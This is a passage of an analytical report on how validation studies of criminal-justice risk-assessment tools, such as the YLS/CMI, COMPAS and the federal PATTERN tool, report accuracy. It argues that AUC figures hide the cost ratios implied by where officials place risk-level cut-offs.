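Russell cites two reports that ignore errors: a study of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI) in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and a 2007 study of the Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument (YASI) in New York State.

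The YLS/CMI was the main tool for young people on probation in Hennepin County. The *YLS/CMI Norming Report* (Skilling and Rud, 2011) supplied local norms, which help staff interpret a young person's score, and the county planned a validation report for June 2013. According to Russell, the county's validation study does not mention false positives or false negatives. This is hard for the public to check because the county's online library, *Community corrections and rehabilitation reports*, does not list the study.

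Orbis Partners, the company that sells the YASI, produced the New York study. Russell writes that it reports AUCs but no false positive or false negative rates. *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice* (Baird, Healy and colleagues, 2013) gives a consistent account, citing an AUC of 0.62 after both 12 and 24 months, but it also cites the study's arrest rates by risk level. High-risk youths were arrested only 3.8 percentage points more often than moderate-risk youths in the first year, and 6.6 points more often over two years. The New York report therefore included some of the data needed to calculate the error rates, even if it did not report them.

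Hennepin County is now replacing its tool. According to its *Assessment in juvenile services*, earlier reforms greatly reduced the number of young people in the system without raising recidivism, but racial disproportion grew. The new tool is supposed to balance accuracy, distribution, equity, equality and utility, and the county has invited young people, families and affected communities to comment. Russell recommended conversations of this kind. They could lead the county to weigh false positives against false negatives, but it does not list this among its goals.

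### Ten agencies compared

The Justice Department funded Baird and colleagues at the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a non-profit research organisation, to compare nine youth tools in ten agencies. Their samples ranged from 119 young people in Arkansas to 27,369 on probation in Florida. They followed most of the young people for 12 months after probation began or after release from a facility, and their main outcome was a new adjudication.

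Staff at each agency also scored the same ten young people from videotaped interviews and case records. They matched an expert's rating at least 75% of the time in only five agencies. Nebraska's probation officers matched it 39% of the time. Some errors that look like failures of a tool may therefore come from how staff fill it in.

The report's main text gives the number of young people and the rate of new adjudications at each risk level, but no false positive or false negative rates. The last column below, calculated from those adjudication rates, shows which relative weights of false positives and false negatives would justify flagging the high-risk level but not the moderate one.

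| Tool and place | Young people | AUC | New adjudication, moderate level | New adjudication, high level | Share at high level | Cost ratios that justify the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCP, Oregon | 12,370 | 0.70 | 14.1% | 22.6% | 16% | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| YASI, Virginia | 1,919 | 0.68 | 27.3% | 41.7% | 22% | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| JSC, boys in Solano County, California | 880 | 0.68 | 47.9% | 64.4% | 43% | 0.6 to 1.1 |
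| CRN, Georgia | 7,412 | 0.64 | 46.9% | 47.1% | 4% | 1.12 to 1.13 |
| Court tool, Arizona | 7,589 | 0.62 | 22.4% | 29.0% | 54% | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| PACT, Florida probation | 27,369 | 0.59 and 0.63 | 44.4% | 51.8% | 15% | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| YLS/CMI, Nebraska probation | 1,077 | 0.55 | 23.0% | 25.0% | 6% | 3.0 to 3.3 |

Florida has two AUCs because its tool produces two scores, and the table combines its top two levels.

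The same risk label can correspond to very different rates of new adjudications in different states. In Florida, 30% of the young people at the low level had a new adjudication within a year, compared with 22.6% at Oregon's high level. Baird and colleagues note that Oregon's arrest rates were not very different from those elsewhere, so part of the gap may arise because its courts adjudicate fewer cases. Either way, an official who moved from Oregon to Florida and kept treating "high risk" as a reason for close supervision would be weighing false positives against false negatives differently without knowing it.

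### Separation between risk levels

Baird and colleagues argue that AUCs and correlations are useful but inadequate, because agencies act on risk levels. In their view, a good tool produces levels with clearly different failure rates and puts a useful number of people in each. A tool can have a high AUC while placing nearly everyone at one level.

Their best evidence comes from Florida, where they rescored the state's male probationers with a close approximation of the JSC, a ten-item scale that Solano County uses for boys. Its AUC was 0.63, barely above the 0.60 and 0.62 for the PACT's two scores. But the gap in rates of new adjudications between the lowest and highest risk levels grew from 25.5 percentage points with the PACT to 37.7 with the JSC, mainly because the PACT had rated 66% of the boys low risk and the JSC split most of that group in two.

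The Dispersion Index for Risk (DIFR) summarises the separation between risk levels in one number. For each level, the analyst takes the logarithm of the odds of failure and subtracts the logarithm of the odds for everyone. The DIFR is the square root of the average squared difference, weighted by the size of each level. It is 0 if youth at every level fail at the same rate. Among the tools the agencies were already using, Oregon's had the highest overall figure, 0.71, and the YLS/CMI in Nebraska's probation office had 0.15.

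Like the AUC, the DIFR poorly reflects differences in the number of arrests. It is 1.26 for the invented county in the earlier sections and 1.30 for the quieter county, which has a tenth as many arrests.

The failure rates are much more useful, because the closer the rates of two levels are, the fewer cost ratios justify a line between them. The failure rates of Georgia's moderate and high levels differ by 0.2 percentage points, so treating the two levels differently makes sense only at a cost ratio of about 1.12 or 1.13, and nobody can specify their values that precisely. Separation between levels can therefore show that a line is useless, but not that it is in the right place.

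Changing a cut-off does little when the scores are weak, as happened in Nebraska. Officials there had lowered the threshold for high risk from 23 points to 16, but recidivism rates at the moderate and high levels still differed by only two percentage points. A later report, the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Recidivism Rates for Nebraska Juvenile Probationers*, covers young people who left probation between 2010 and 2015 and breaks down their recidivism by YLS/CMI level, as Baird and colleagues wanted.

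### What happens when researchers move the lines

Baird and colleagues proposed new cut-offs for Georgia, where the CRN scores young people from 3 to 9 and the state counted 8 and 9 as high risk. They suggested starting the high level at 6, which merges the old moderate and high levels, and making 5 the new moderate level. This raises the DIFR from 0.40 to 0.47, and they describe the result as better distribution and greater separation.

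The proposal also raises the number of young people at the high level from 325 to about 1,720. The increase consists of roughly 650 who had a new adjudication and roughly 740 who did not. Georgia uses the tool to inform supervision, commitment to a facility and placement, so the change might do real harm to the second group. The new cutoff is justified if a false negative is between 1.1 and 1.8 times as bad as a false positive, a wider range than before. A state could reasonably choose this cutoff, but the report does not present it as a choice about how to weigh the two errors.

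In Arizona their revision went the other way. The state's court tool put more than half of young people at the high level, and a new tool built from the same data put 16% there:

| For every 1,000 young people | Existing tool | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| At the high level | 535 | 160 |
| At the high level, no new adjudication | 380 | 99 |
| Below the high level, new adjudication | 84 | 184 |

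Baird and colleagues write that the revision reduced "over-classification". If a high-risk rating counts as a positive prediction, the revision removes about 280 false positives and adds about 100 false negatives, so it is an improvement only if a false negative is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a false positive. Arizona might well accept that weighting. But calling the old tool's high-risk group too large assumes a view of how bad each error is, and someone more worried about missed offenders could call the new tool's group too small.

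### The dissent over AUC

The study's advisory board included people who had developed or sold some of the tools. Five of its members, led by the psychologist Jennifer Skeem, published a dissent in the same report. They consider the AUC the best statistic for comparing tools across places because base rates do not affect it, and the base rates in this study ranged from 11% to 51%. They also object that Baird and colleagues changed the items and the cut-offs together, so nobody can tell which change helped.

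The Arizona figures support that objection. The AUC was 0.62 for the existing tool and 0.63 for the revised one, so the new tool ranked young people about as well as the old one and differed mainly in where it set the cut-offs. The dissenters also describe an experiment in which researchers cut up the items of four established tools, mixed them in a coffee can and drew items at random to make four new tools. These predicted offending about as well as the originals. If many tools rank people about equally well, the position of the cut-offs matters more than the choice of tool.

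Baird and colleagues reply that moving the cut-offs alone produced a significant improvement only in Georgia. They add that repeated validations in Florida found AUCs similar to those of the newer scales but never produced comparable separation between risk levels. The Florida argument is weaker than it seems, because a validation can test a tool without trying to redraw its levels. But they are right that in practice an agency needs to know the failure rate at each level, and the dissenters do not dispute that classifications matter.

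Both sides had interests at stake. Three of the five dissenters had direct ties to tools in the study, and Baird had helped create the Solano scales. Baird and colleagues reply that the JSC is free to use and that their organisation does not market it.

The reports all recommend that each agency check its cut-offs against its own cases, although a foundation-funded guide had advised that a tool validated in three places needs no local validation. Such checks can come years after a tool is adopted. North Dakota adopted the YASI statewide in 2002, and *Juvenile risk assessment* (Matz and Martinez, 2019) examined its predictive validity there 17 years later.

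### Cut-offs in Florida and Virginia

Florida's PACT assigns risk levels from a matrix of two scores, one for criminal history and one for social history, so it has no single cut-off. Baird and colleagues refused the dissenters' request to add the two scores and report one AUC, because that AUC would describe "a scoring system that does not exist". Depending on how the points were divided, a total of 14 could be low risk while a total of 12 could be moderately high. The PSA's release matrices raise the same problem.

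The matrix's risk levels also meant different things for different groups. Among young people released from Florida's facilities, 34.5% of Black youths at the low level had a new adjudication, compared with 32.9% of white youths at the moderate level. Baird and colleagues count this as a failure of equity, which they define as each risk level having the same meaning for every group. Their definition is close to the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

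On the YASI, Virginia set the high-risk cut-off at 39 points for boys and 53 for girls. Different cut-offs can reflect a single weighting of false positives against false negatives if girls are less likely than boys with the same score to have a new adjudication. But girls at the high level had a new adjudication less often (21.2%) than girls at the moderate level (24.2%), and no weighting can justify treating the lower-risk group more strictly. Only about 50 girls scored at the high level, so the reversal may be chance.

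The Virginia figures also allow a check by race, taking the high level as the flag.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| New adjudication, all young people | 20% | 33% |
| Flagged people with no new adjudication | 65% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 19% |

Russell argues that the group with the lower base rate will have more false positives. That is true here if false positives are measured as a share of flagged youths, because white youths had the higher share with no new adjudication, at 65%. But among youths with no new adjudication, Black youths were slightly more likely to have been flagged. An agency comparing the groups' false positives has to decide whether to measure them as a share of flagged youths or of youths with no new adjudication.

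### Detention screening

Detention screening is a separate decision, made soon after an arrest, about whether to hold a child until a court hearing. Intake staff add up points, and a local committee often sets the total at which staff hold the child.

The dissenters use detention to illustrate how an agency should set a cut-off. They write that a tool needs only two levels to find low-risk children to divert, and that the agency can move the cut-off, within limits, to reflect its "weighting of public safety, youth rights, and resource concerns". This is the closest anyone in the report comes to a cost ratio, but the dissenters do not ask agencies to write the weighting down. Because the weighting includes resources, an agency short of beds could move the cut-off without changing its view of false positives and false negatives.

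A committee can't reuse a probation tool's cutoff for detention, because the two decisions cover different periods. Young people at Oregon's high risk level had a 22.6% chance of a new adjudication over a year, or about 2% a month if the risk were spread evenly. At that rate, holding all of them for a month would be justified only if one missed offence were roughly 50 times as bad as a needless month in detention. The risk may be higher in the first weeks after an arrest, which would lower that ratio, but a committee would need data on those weeks to know.

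A county can measure rearrests only among the children it releases. Suppose it screens 1,000 arrested children, holds 200 and releases 800, and the police rearrest 80 of the released children before their hearings. The county can report a failure rate of 10%. If 40% of the held children would also have been rearrested, it detained 120 children needlessly, and if only 15% would have been, it detained 170 needlessly. The reported rate is 10% in both cases, but detaining the whole group is justified only if a missed rearrest is considered more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention in the first case, and more than 5.7 times as bad in the second.

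A committee that judged its detention cutoff only by failures among released children would also have a reason to detain too many. It could lower the failure rate by detaining the riskiest of the children it now releases, and the results would not show the added false positives. The Michigan estimates described earlier suggest that these unseen errors can be harmful.

Solano County's probation data have the opposite gap because Baird and colleagues could not obtain records of informal probation, where the county usually placed low-scoring youths. Any of these youths who went on to offend were false negatives that the study could not count. The missing cases also help explain why 51% of the boys in the sample had a new adjudication, the highest rate in the study.

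## Probation, parole, sentencing and prison reports

After conviction, courts and prisons use risk scores to decide whether to send someone to prison, how closely to supervise them, and when to release them. Researchers report the same measures for most of these tools as for pretrial tools. This section covers PATTERN, the federal prison tool, in more detail because the Justice Department publishes enough counts for a reader to calculate its errors. The selective labels problem also largely doesn't affect those counts. Most federal prisoners serve a fixed term and are released whatever their score, so researchers can see what happened to the people the tool would have flagged.

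### Supervision in the community

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to assess people on probation or supervised release after prison. They score 15 items on criminal history, education and work, drug and alcohol use, social ties and attitudes. The total score places the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how often the officer sees them. Researchers at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which built the tool, reported AUCs of about 0.71 to 0.78 for predicting reoffending.

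The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the PCRA among the tools that researchers have tested for differential prediction, which occurs when people of different races with the same score have different chances of the outcome. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found little of it in the PCRA in 2016. A given score meant about the same chance of arrest for Black and white people, but Black people had higher scores on average, mostly because of their criminal records. A single cut-off on such a tool weighs false positives against false negatives in the same way for both groups, but it will usually flag a larger share of Black people than white people among those who are not arrested again, as happened in Broward County.

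In 2012, New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services published a validation of COMPAS-Probation, the version of COMPAS that probation departments outside New York City use. The study, by Sharon Lansing, covered more than 16,000 probationers and reported an AUC of 0.71 for new arrests. Based on this study, ProPublica later described the tool as 71% accurate. That misreads the AUC, because the share of correct predictions would depend on New York's score cutoffs.

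University of Cincinnati researchers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System from interviews with more than 1,800 people. They reported correlations and the rearrest rate at each risk level but, like the developer of Minnesota's tool, did not give a ratio for weighing false positives against false negatives.

### What a PATTERN level changes for a prisoner

Congress required a risk tool for federal prisons in the First Step Act of 2018, and the attorney general introduced PATTERN the next year in the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019). PATTERN has four scales, two for each sex. One predicts "general recidivism", meaning any arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. The other predicts an arrest for violence. Each scale sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and the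 Bureau of Prisons uses the higher of a person's two risk levels.

The important cutoff is between low and medium risk. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they remain in good standing with the programme rules. According to GAO, those at minimum or low risk earn five more days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over 360 days, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120. People at medium or high risk must petition the warden before any of their credits count. A prisoner wrongly rated medium therefore loses about two months of credit for each year served and may be unable to use the rest.

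One advantage of being flagged as medium or high risk is that it may help a prisoner get a place in a programme meant to reduce reoffending. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), issued in May, requires staff to weigh that risk level, among other factors, when they fill places. The benefit may be large for someone who needs the programme but is small for someone who does not.

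Many prisoners cannot earn the credits because of the crime they committed. Among people released in the 2019 fiscal year, 57% of the men and 88% of the women had offences that qualified for the credits, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

Under the point tables, a few points can separate medium risk from low risk. One example is a 35-year-old man in prison for a non-violent offence, with no history of violence or escapes and no disciplinary reports. On the general scale, he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for a fairly long criminal record, and loses 2 for his high school diploma. His untreated drug problem adds nothing. His total of 43 puts him at medium risk, which runs from 40 to 54. If he completes residential drug treatment, he loses 4 points and drops to 39, which is low risk. His score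 on the violence scale is low either way.

GAO notes that a man aged 26 to 29 gets 28 points for his age and cannot reach minimum risk, which ends at 5 points. Education, treatment and programmes can take off at most 22 points, which leaves him with 6.

Until the Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, prison staff added up these scores by hand and often got them wrong. The Bureau's researchers compared the recorded levels of everyone in custody on one day in November 2020 with levels calculated by computer, and more than 20% did not match. Changing the cut-offs cannot correct errors of this kind.

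### From the AUC to error rates

PATTERN's developers judged it mainly by the AUC. In 2019 they reported AUCs of 0.80 on the general scale and 0.78 on the violence scale for men, and 0.79 and 0.77 for women. They described these results as better than tools for American prisoners commonly achieve. The law professor Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, objected that the AUC is a weak proxy for accuracy.

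The National Institute of Justice then hired outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review the tool every year, as the First Step Act requires. They found mistakes in how the developers had coded the data. Correcting these changed the weights for 37 of 60 possible item scores, so they rebuilt the tool as version 1.3. In their 2021 report, its AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.79, based on each person's last assessment before release.

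In the same report, the National Institute of Justice acknowledged that the AUC is useful for comparing tools but less useful for gauging "the accuracy of a risk tool as used in practice", and that it does not show how accurate the high-risk label is. The violence scales had AUCs of around 0.75 to 0.78, yet 70% to 80% of the people they placed at medium or high risk had no violent arrest within three years. The Institute also warned against relying on correct predictions of safety for reassurance. Only 5% of the women were arrested for violence, so rating every woman as lower risk would have been right 95% of the time.

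The consultants therefore added positive predictive value, negative predictive value, the false positive rate and the false negative rate to the AUC, counting people rated medium or high risk as flagged. The 2021 text swaps the denominators of the last two, dividing false positives by the number of people who reoffended and false negatives by the number who did not. The note under the results table defines both rates correctly, as does the 2024 report.

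The 2024 report gives AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 at the last assessment for 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. It also gives counts of people who did and did not reoffend at every risk level, by sex and race and after one, two and three years, so readers can calculate error rates. Few of the validation reports discussed here publish this much detail. Everyone in this group left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, so their scores could not have affected their release dates, which makes the counts easier to interpret.

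The consultants expected the next report to cover people released in the 2020 fiscal year, the earliest group who might have earned credits because of their scores. GAO's January 2026 report still describes the August 2024 study as the latest, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of published reports, *AG Reports on FSA*, has no newer validation of PATTERN. A 2025 journal article by Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, again found the tool highly predictive, but found that it overpredicted reoffending for some racial groups and underpredicted it for others. The evidence on how PATTERN works therefore still comes from people who were never subject to it.

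### Where PATTERN's cut-offs came from

The developers described their first cut-offs as multiples of the base rate, the overall rate of reoffending. For example, they first set the high-risk threshold on the general scales at 1.66 times that rate, and lowered it to 1.5 times in a revised version.

A cut-off set at a multiple of the base rate implies how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, but that ratio changes with the base rate. In the data used to build version 1.3, 47.7% of people reoffended within three years. One and a half times that is about 72%, which is the right cut-off if a false negative is 0.4 times as bad as a false positive. If reoffending fell by half, the same multiple would give a cut-off of 36%, which implies that a false negative is 1.8 times as bad. Officials would then be treating a missed reoffender as more than four times as bad as before, only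 because reoffending had become less common.

The multiples may not have been the real basis for the cut-offs. The 2021 review notes that the multiples changed between versions while the share of prisoners at each level stayed about the same. On the violence scales, the multiple for high risk went from 1.33 to 2.0. The consultants concluded that the developers had apparently chosen the multiples to produce a particular distribution of prisoners, and for version 1.3 the consultants copied that distribution as closely as they could. The cut-offs thus preserved an earlier decision about how many people to place at each level, and the 2021 review does not justify the original shares by how bad each kind of error is.

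In April 2022 the attorney general, Merrick Garland, changed the cutoffs on the general scales. The minimum score for medium risk rose from 33 points in the consultants' version to 40 for men, and from 35 to 39 for women. The man with 39 points in the example above is rated low because of this change.

The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), quoted in the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), says the change was meant to let more people earn credits, reduce racial and ethnic disparities, and continue to protect the public. An accountable official had publicly moved a cut-off and given reasons that bear on both kinds of error, but he did not say how many additional missed reoffenders he would accept for each prisoner no longer wrongly flagged.

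The error rates changed far more than the AUC. On the men's general scale, the AUC was 0.79 for people released in the 2017 fiscal year, whom the consultants classified using the old cut-offs, and 0.78 for those released in 2019, whom they classified using the new ones. The false positive rate fell from 36% to 29%, and the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not flag rose from 20% to 30%. Differences between the two groups may explain some of this, but a higher cut-off should produce this pattern.

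The violence scales offset part of the change to the general scale because their own cut-offs stayed the same. Under the old general-scale cut-offs, about 1.3% of men were in the higher-risk group only because of their violence score. Under the new ones, 4.5% were, or 1,597 of the 35,136 men released in 2019. Their lower rating on the general scale did not move these men out of the higher-risk group.

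### The cost ratio at the line between low and medium

The 2024 report gives enough counts to apply the cut-off rule to the line between low and medium risk. The table uses three-year outcomes and treats medium or high risk as a flag. Its last column gives the relative weights of false positives and false negatives at which it makes sense to flag the medium level but not the low one.

| Scale | AUC | False positives | False negatives | Reoffended, low level | Reoffended, medium level | Cost ratios that justify the line |
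|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.775 | 5,393 | 4,963 | 31% | 59% | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Men, violence | 0.770 | 10,849 | 1,486 | 10% | 21% | 3.7 to 8.7 |
| Women, general | 0.776 | 381 | 1,031 | 34% | 56% | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Women, violence | 0.745 | 320 | 216 | 7% | 17% | 4.8 to 12.7 |

On the men's general scale, 5,053 men at the medium level reoffended and 3,529 did not. Flagging everyone at that level adds 3,529 false positives and removes 5,053 false negatives, so it is worthwhile if a false negative is at least 0.7 times as bad as a false positive. At the low level, 4,617 men reoffended and 10,067 did not, so flagging them too would be worthwhile only if a false negative were more than 2.2 times as bad as a false positive.

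The AUC reveals little about a scale's errors. The general scales for men and women have practically the same AUC, and their cutoffs imply almost the same range of cost ratios. But the men's scale wrongly flags 29% of those who do not reoffend and misses 30% of those who do, while the women's scale wrongly flags 11% and misses 64%, because far fewer women score above the cutoff. An official who saw only the error rates might think the department was more lenient towards women, even though it weighed the errors in about the same way for both.

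The implied weight on misses is also higher on the violence scale than on the general scale, as most people would expect. The cutoff lines imply that missing an arrest for violence is roughly four to thirteen times as bad as a needless flag, while missing a reoffender of any kind and flagging someone needlessly are about equally bad. These values are defensible, but they come from copying an earlier distribution and then adjusting two of the four lines.

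A regression in the 2024 report allows a closer estimate for men on the general scale. For a man whose score did not change in prison, the odds of reoffending within three years were about 0.13 × 1.05^score. At the new line of 40 points, the odds are 0.92, which is a risk of about 48% and a cost ratio of 1.1. At the old line of 33 points, the odds are 0.65, a risk of 39% and a cost ratio of 1.5. The published coefficients are rounded, so the true ratio at the new line could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.4. On this estimate, Garland's decision cut the relative weight of a missed reoffender by a little under a third.

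These ratios depend on several assumptions, including the length of the follow-up. After one year, 16% of men at the low level and 35% at the medium level had reoffended, and the range for the same cut-off becomes 1.8 to 5.3. After two years it is 1.0 to 3.0. The department built the tool on three-year outcomes, so three years is the natural choice for describing its cut-offs, but going without the First Step Act's credits does not postpone anyone's release by three years.

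A more careful calculation would count only the harm that the flag prevents. A man at the medium level loses about 60 days of credit for each year served, but he will be released anyway. Suppose the loss delays his release by 60 days and his first-year risk is spread evenly over the year. The chance that he would have reoffended in those 60 days is about 6% at the medium level and under 3% at the low level. The line between the two levels is then justified only if one such offence is between about 16 and 37 times as bad as holding someone needlessly for two months. The true ratio will differ, because people tend to reoffend soon after release and some credits lead to a halfway house rather than freedom. But because the decision affects so little time, PATTERN's line does not treat the two errors as about equally bad.

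The outcome also mixes serious and trivial failures. General recidivism includes returns to prison for breaking the rules of supervision and arrests that never lead to a conviction. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to this in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), and asked the Department of Justice to count only new convictions, or at least to leave out returns for technical violations. If some of the 4,963 men counted as false negatives had only missed appointments, a ratio of 1 gives those failures the same weight as a robbery.

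The department had cited a lack of conviction data, and in September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect it. Switching to convictions would lower the base rate. With the same cut-offs, it would also raise the implied cost ratio, because fewer people at the medium level would count as reoffenders. The department would have to move the cut-offs to keep its weighting unchanged, and to do that deliberately it would need to know what the weighting was.

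The ACLU called the setting of cut-offs "a policy choice". Garland's decision in 2022 to change the cut-offs for policy reasons, while the scoring stayed the same, supports that description.

### One line, different weights by race

The same PATTERN score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different racial groups. GAO reports that in the 2024 analysis the general scale overpredicted reoffending by more than 6% for Black men and by 8% for Black women, compared with white people of the same sex. It underpredicted reoffending for Native Americans by 11% to 13%.

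The counts show what this does at the line between low and medium.

| General scale, three years | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, everyone | 43% | 50% | 34% | 27% |
| Reoffended, medium level | 63% | 55% | 59% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 11% | 13% |
| Reoffenders not flagged | 37% | 23% | 64% | 57% |
| Cost ratios that justify the line | 0.6 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

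Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to be rated medium or high risk. Some of that gap would exist even if the scores were equally accurate for both groups, because Black men reoffended at a higher rate. That does not explain the gap among women, because Black women reoffended less often than white women. Among women who did not reoffend, the tool still flagged a slightly larger share of Black women.

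The effect also appears in the cost ratios. To justify flagging white women at the medium level, an official has to consider a false negative at least 0.7 times as bad as a false positive. For Black women the minimum is 1.2. Only 153 Black women were at the medium level, so their figure is uncertain, but the direction of the difference agrees with the consultants' own tests. A single cost ratio between 1.2 and 1.6 would justify the line for all four groups, so the department could defend it without claiming that errors matter differently by race.

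Raising the cut-offs in 2022 made a larger share of minority prisoners eligible for the extra credits. According to the National Institute of Justice, disparities shrank for every group on both general scales, except between white and Hispanic women, where the disparity did not change. The department acknowledged that the new cut-offs would not correct the scores. Raising cut-offs is an awkward way to deal with overprediction, because it changes the weight on errors for everyone to offset a fault that affects some groups. If the department believed its previous weighting was right, the remedy would be to correct the scores. Raising the cut-offs was right regardless of the disparities if the department believed the old ones flagged too many people of every race.

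### Virginia's quota for diversion

Virginia's risk assessment tool began with a goal for what share of people to keep out of prison. In 1994 the state's legislature abolished parole and told its new sentencing commission to develop a tool for people convicted of felonies. The commission was to study whether 25% of non-violent offenders headed for prison could receive other punishments instead, such as probation or a treatment programme, with due regard for public safety.

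The commission based its tool on the reconviction records of people sentenced for property and drug crimes. It then looked for a threshold score that would divert about a quarter of eligible people from prison. People who scored at or below the threshold received a recommendation for an alternative to prison, which judges could reject. The commission made the tool available statewide in 2002. The legislature then asked whether more people could safely qualify, and in 2004 the commission raised the threshold from 35 points to 38.

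In this scheme, a false positive is someone above the threshold whom a judge sends to prison but who would not have reoffended, and a false negative is someone whom the state diverts and who does reoffend. The legislature's 25% target determined the balance between them. Most places have no such explicit number chosen by an elected body. But the target is a share of people, not a ratio of how much each error matters, so the weight it gives each error depends on how risky those people are.

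The invented county shows how much the weight implied by a quota can change with risk. Suppose that all 4,000 people there are headed for prison and that the county diverts the least risky quarter, the 1,000 people with a 5% risk. The next group has a 15% risk, so this cutoff is justified if a false negative is between 5.7 and 19 times as bad as a false positive. If every group's risk were half as high, the quota would divert the same people, but the cutoff would be justified only if a false negative were between 12 and 39 times as bad. A county that considers a false negative ten times as bad should then divert half of its people, but the quota would limit it to a quarter.

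Another problem with the quota is that a defendant's sentence can depend on who else is charged. If prosecutors began to charge more low-risk people with felonies, the least risky quarter would become safer, and someone whose score once qualified for diversion might go to prison. Virginia's commission avoided abrupt changes of this kind by setting a points threshold and revising it occasionally, instead of ranking each year's defendants against one another. The cutoff stayed the same between revisions, but the share of people diverted could move away from 25%.

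There is a reasonable case for starting with a share, because legislators can understand it and check whether the state has met it, and it fits the number of prison beds and treatment places they have paid for. The commission could have kept those advantages and made the weighting visible by publishing the reconviction rates just above and just below the threshold. Legislators deciding whether to raise the threshold from 35 points to 38 would then have known they were choosing how many additional reoffenders to accept for each person spared prison. In Philadelphia and Washington, DC, officials were given that kind of trade-off as a ratio before analysts built the forecasts.

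## What reviews of many studies found, and what guidance and law require

The validation reports described so far are a selection, as were those in Russell's scan. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study that meets stated criteria, so these reviews are a better guide to what validation studies usually report. They support Russell's claim that the studies concentrate on the AUC. They are less useful for learning whether agencies weigh the two errors, because the reviewers were collecting evidence on how well tools predict.

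### What the studies report

For *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues searched for validation studies of 11 tools that commonly inform sentences. They found 36 studies from seven countries, covering 597,665 people. Most reported only the AUC, and most gave no rates of false positives or false negatives, though the review gives no exact count of those that did. Only two of the 36 reported calibration, and only one plotted sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off.

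Both calibration studies tested the Static-99, a tool for predicting new sexual offences. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many arrests as occurred. If it overestimated risk by that factor at every score, a man with a predicted risk of 25% would have a true risk of about 13%. Officials who set the cut-off at 25% because they considered a missed offence three times as bad as a needless flag would then, in effect, be treating it as 6.6 times as bad.

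For their main analysis, Fazel and colleagues kept only the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no tool developer among the authors. The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies and studies by developers typically reported higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias, but acknowledged that their checklist came from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. In ten of the 16, researchers could usually see only one state's records, so a flagged person who moved away and was arrested elsewhere would be counted as a false positive.

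The search also found no eligible study of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses to divert people from prison, and none of Ohio's system by anyone other than its developers.

*Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies* (Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn, 2013) examined the reporting in 47 studies, published between 1990 and 2011, of 25 tools for assessing the risk of violence. All 47 reported an AUC, but the definitions were inconsistent and the interpretations of the findings were often wrong. ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it described an AUC of 0.71 as 71% accuracy. Other measures, such as correlations, appeared in 60% of the studies, usually without a definition or an interpretation.

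Nearly all 25 tools sort people into risk categories, but only a minority of the studies measured how well those categories performed. This is the more serious omission for anyone trying to work out a cost ratio, because agencies act on the categories. Reporting was no better in larger studies, more recent studies, or studies without a developer among the authors.

*Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) is the main American review of tools used in prisons, probation and parole. It covers 53 studies from 1970 to 2012, and the tool's developer conducted nearly a third of them. Its summary of results has columns for AUC, correlation, odds ratio and Somers' d (another measure of ranking), but none for error rates.

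Desmarais and Singh write that very few of the studies reported calibration. Citing the review of 47 studies, they say that less than a quarter of violence studies did, which is at most 11. But they use "calibration" to mean whether people rated high risk went on to reoffend and people rated low risk did not, which is closer to positive predictive value than to agreement between predicted and observed rates. Their complaint therefore also covers some of the information on errors, and suggests that most studies left out both that information and calibration.

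They do give failure rates for the 2010 validation of COMPAS in Broward County, where 7% of people rated low risk, 16% of those rated medium risk and 27% of those rated high risk reoffended. Flagging only the high level would be justified if a false negative were between 2.7 and 5.3 times as bad as a false positive. Flagging the medium level too would be justified if it were between 5.3 and 13 times as bad. A reader can calculate these ranges from the three percentages, but not from the review's label for COMPAS, "good".

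The equivalent review for pretrial tools, *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), covers 11 studies available by the end of 2018. It describes the predictive validity of the six tools studied as typically good to excellent. Validity was generally similar across racial groups, but in three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of colour than for white defendants.

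More recent reviews have not filled the gap. Lawson et al. (2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 tools and did not find strong evidence that the tools worsen racial disparities. The review examined the decisions of judges and other officials, not the accuracy of the scores. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, still found few validation studies with formal measures of calibration.

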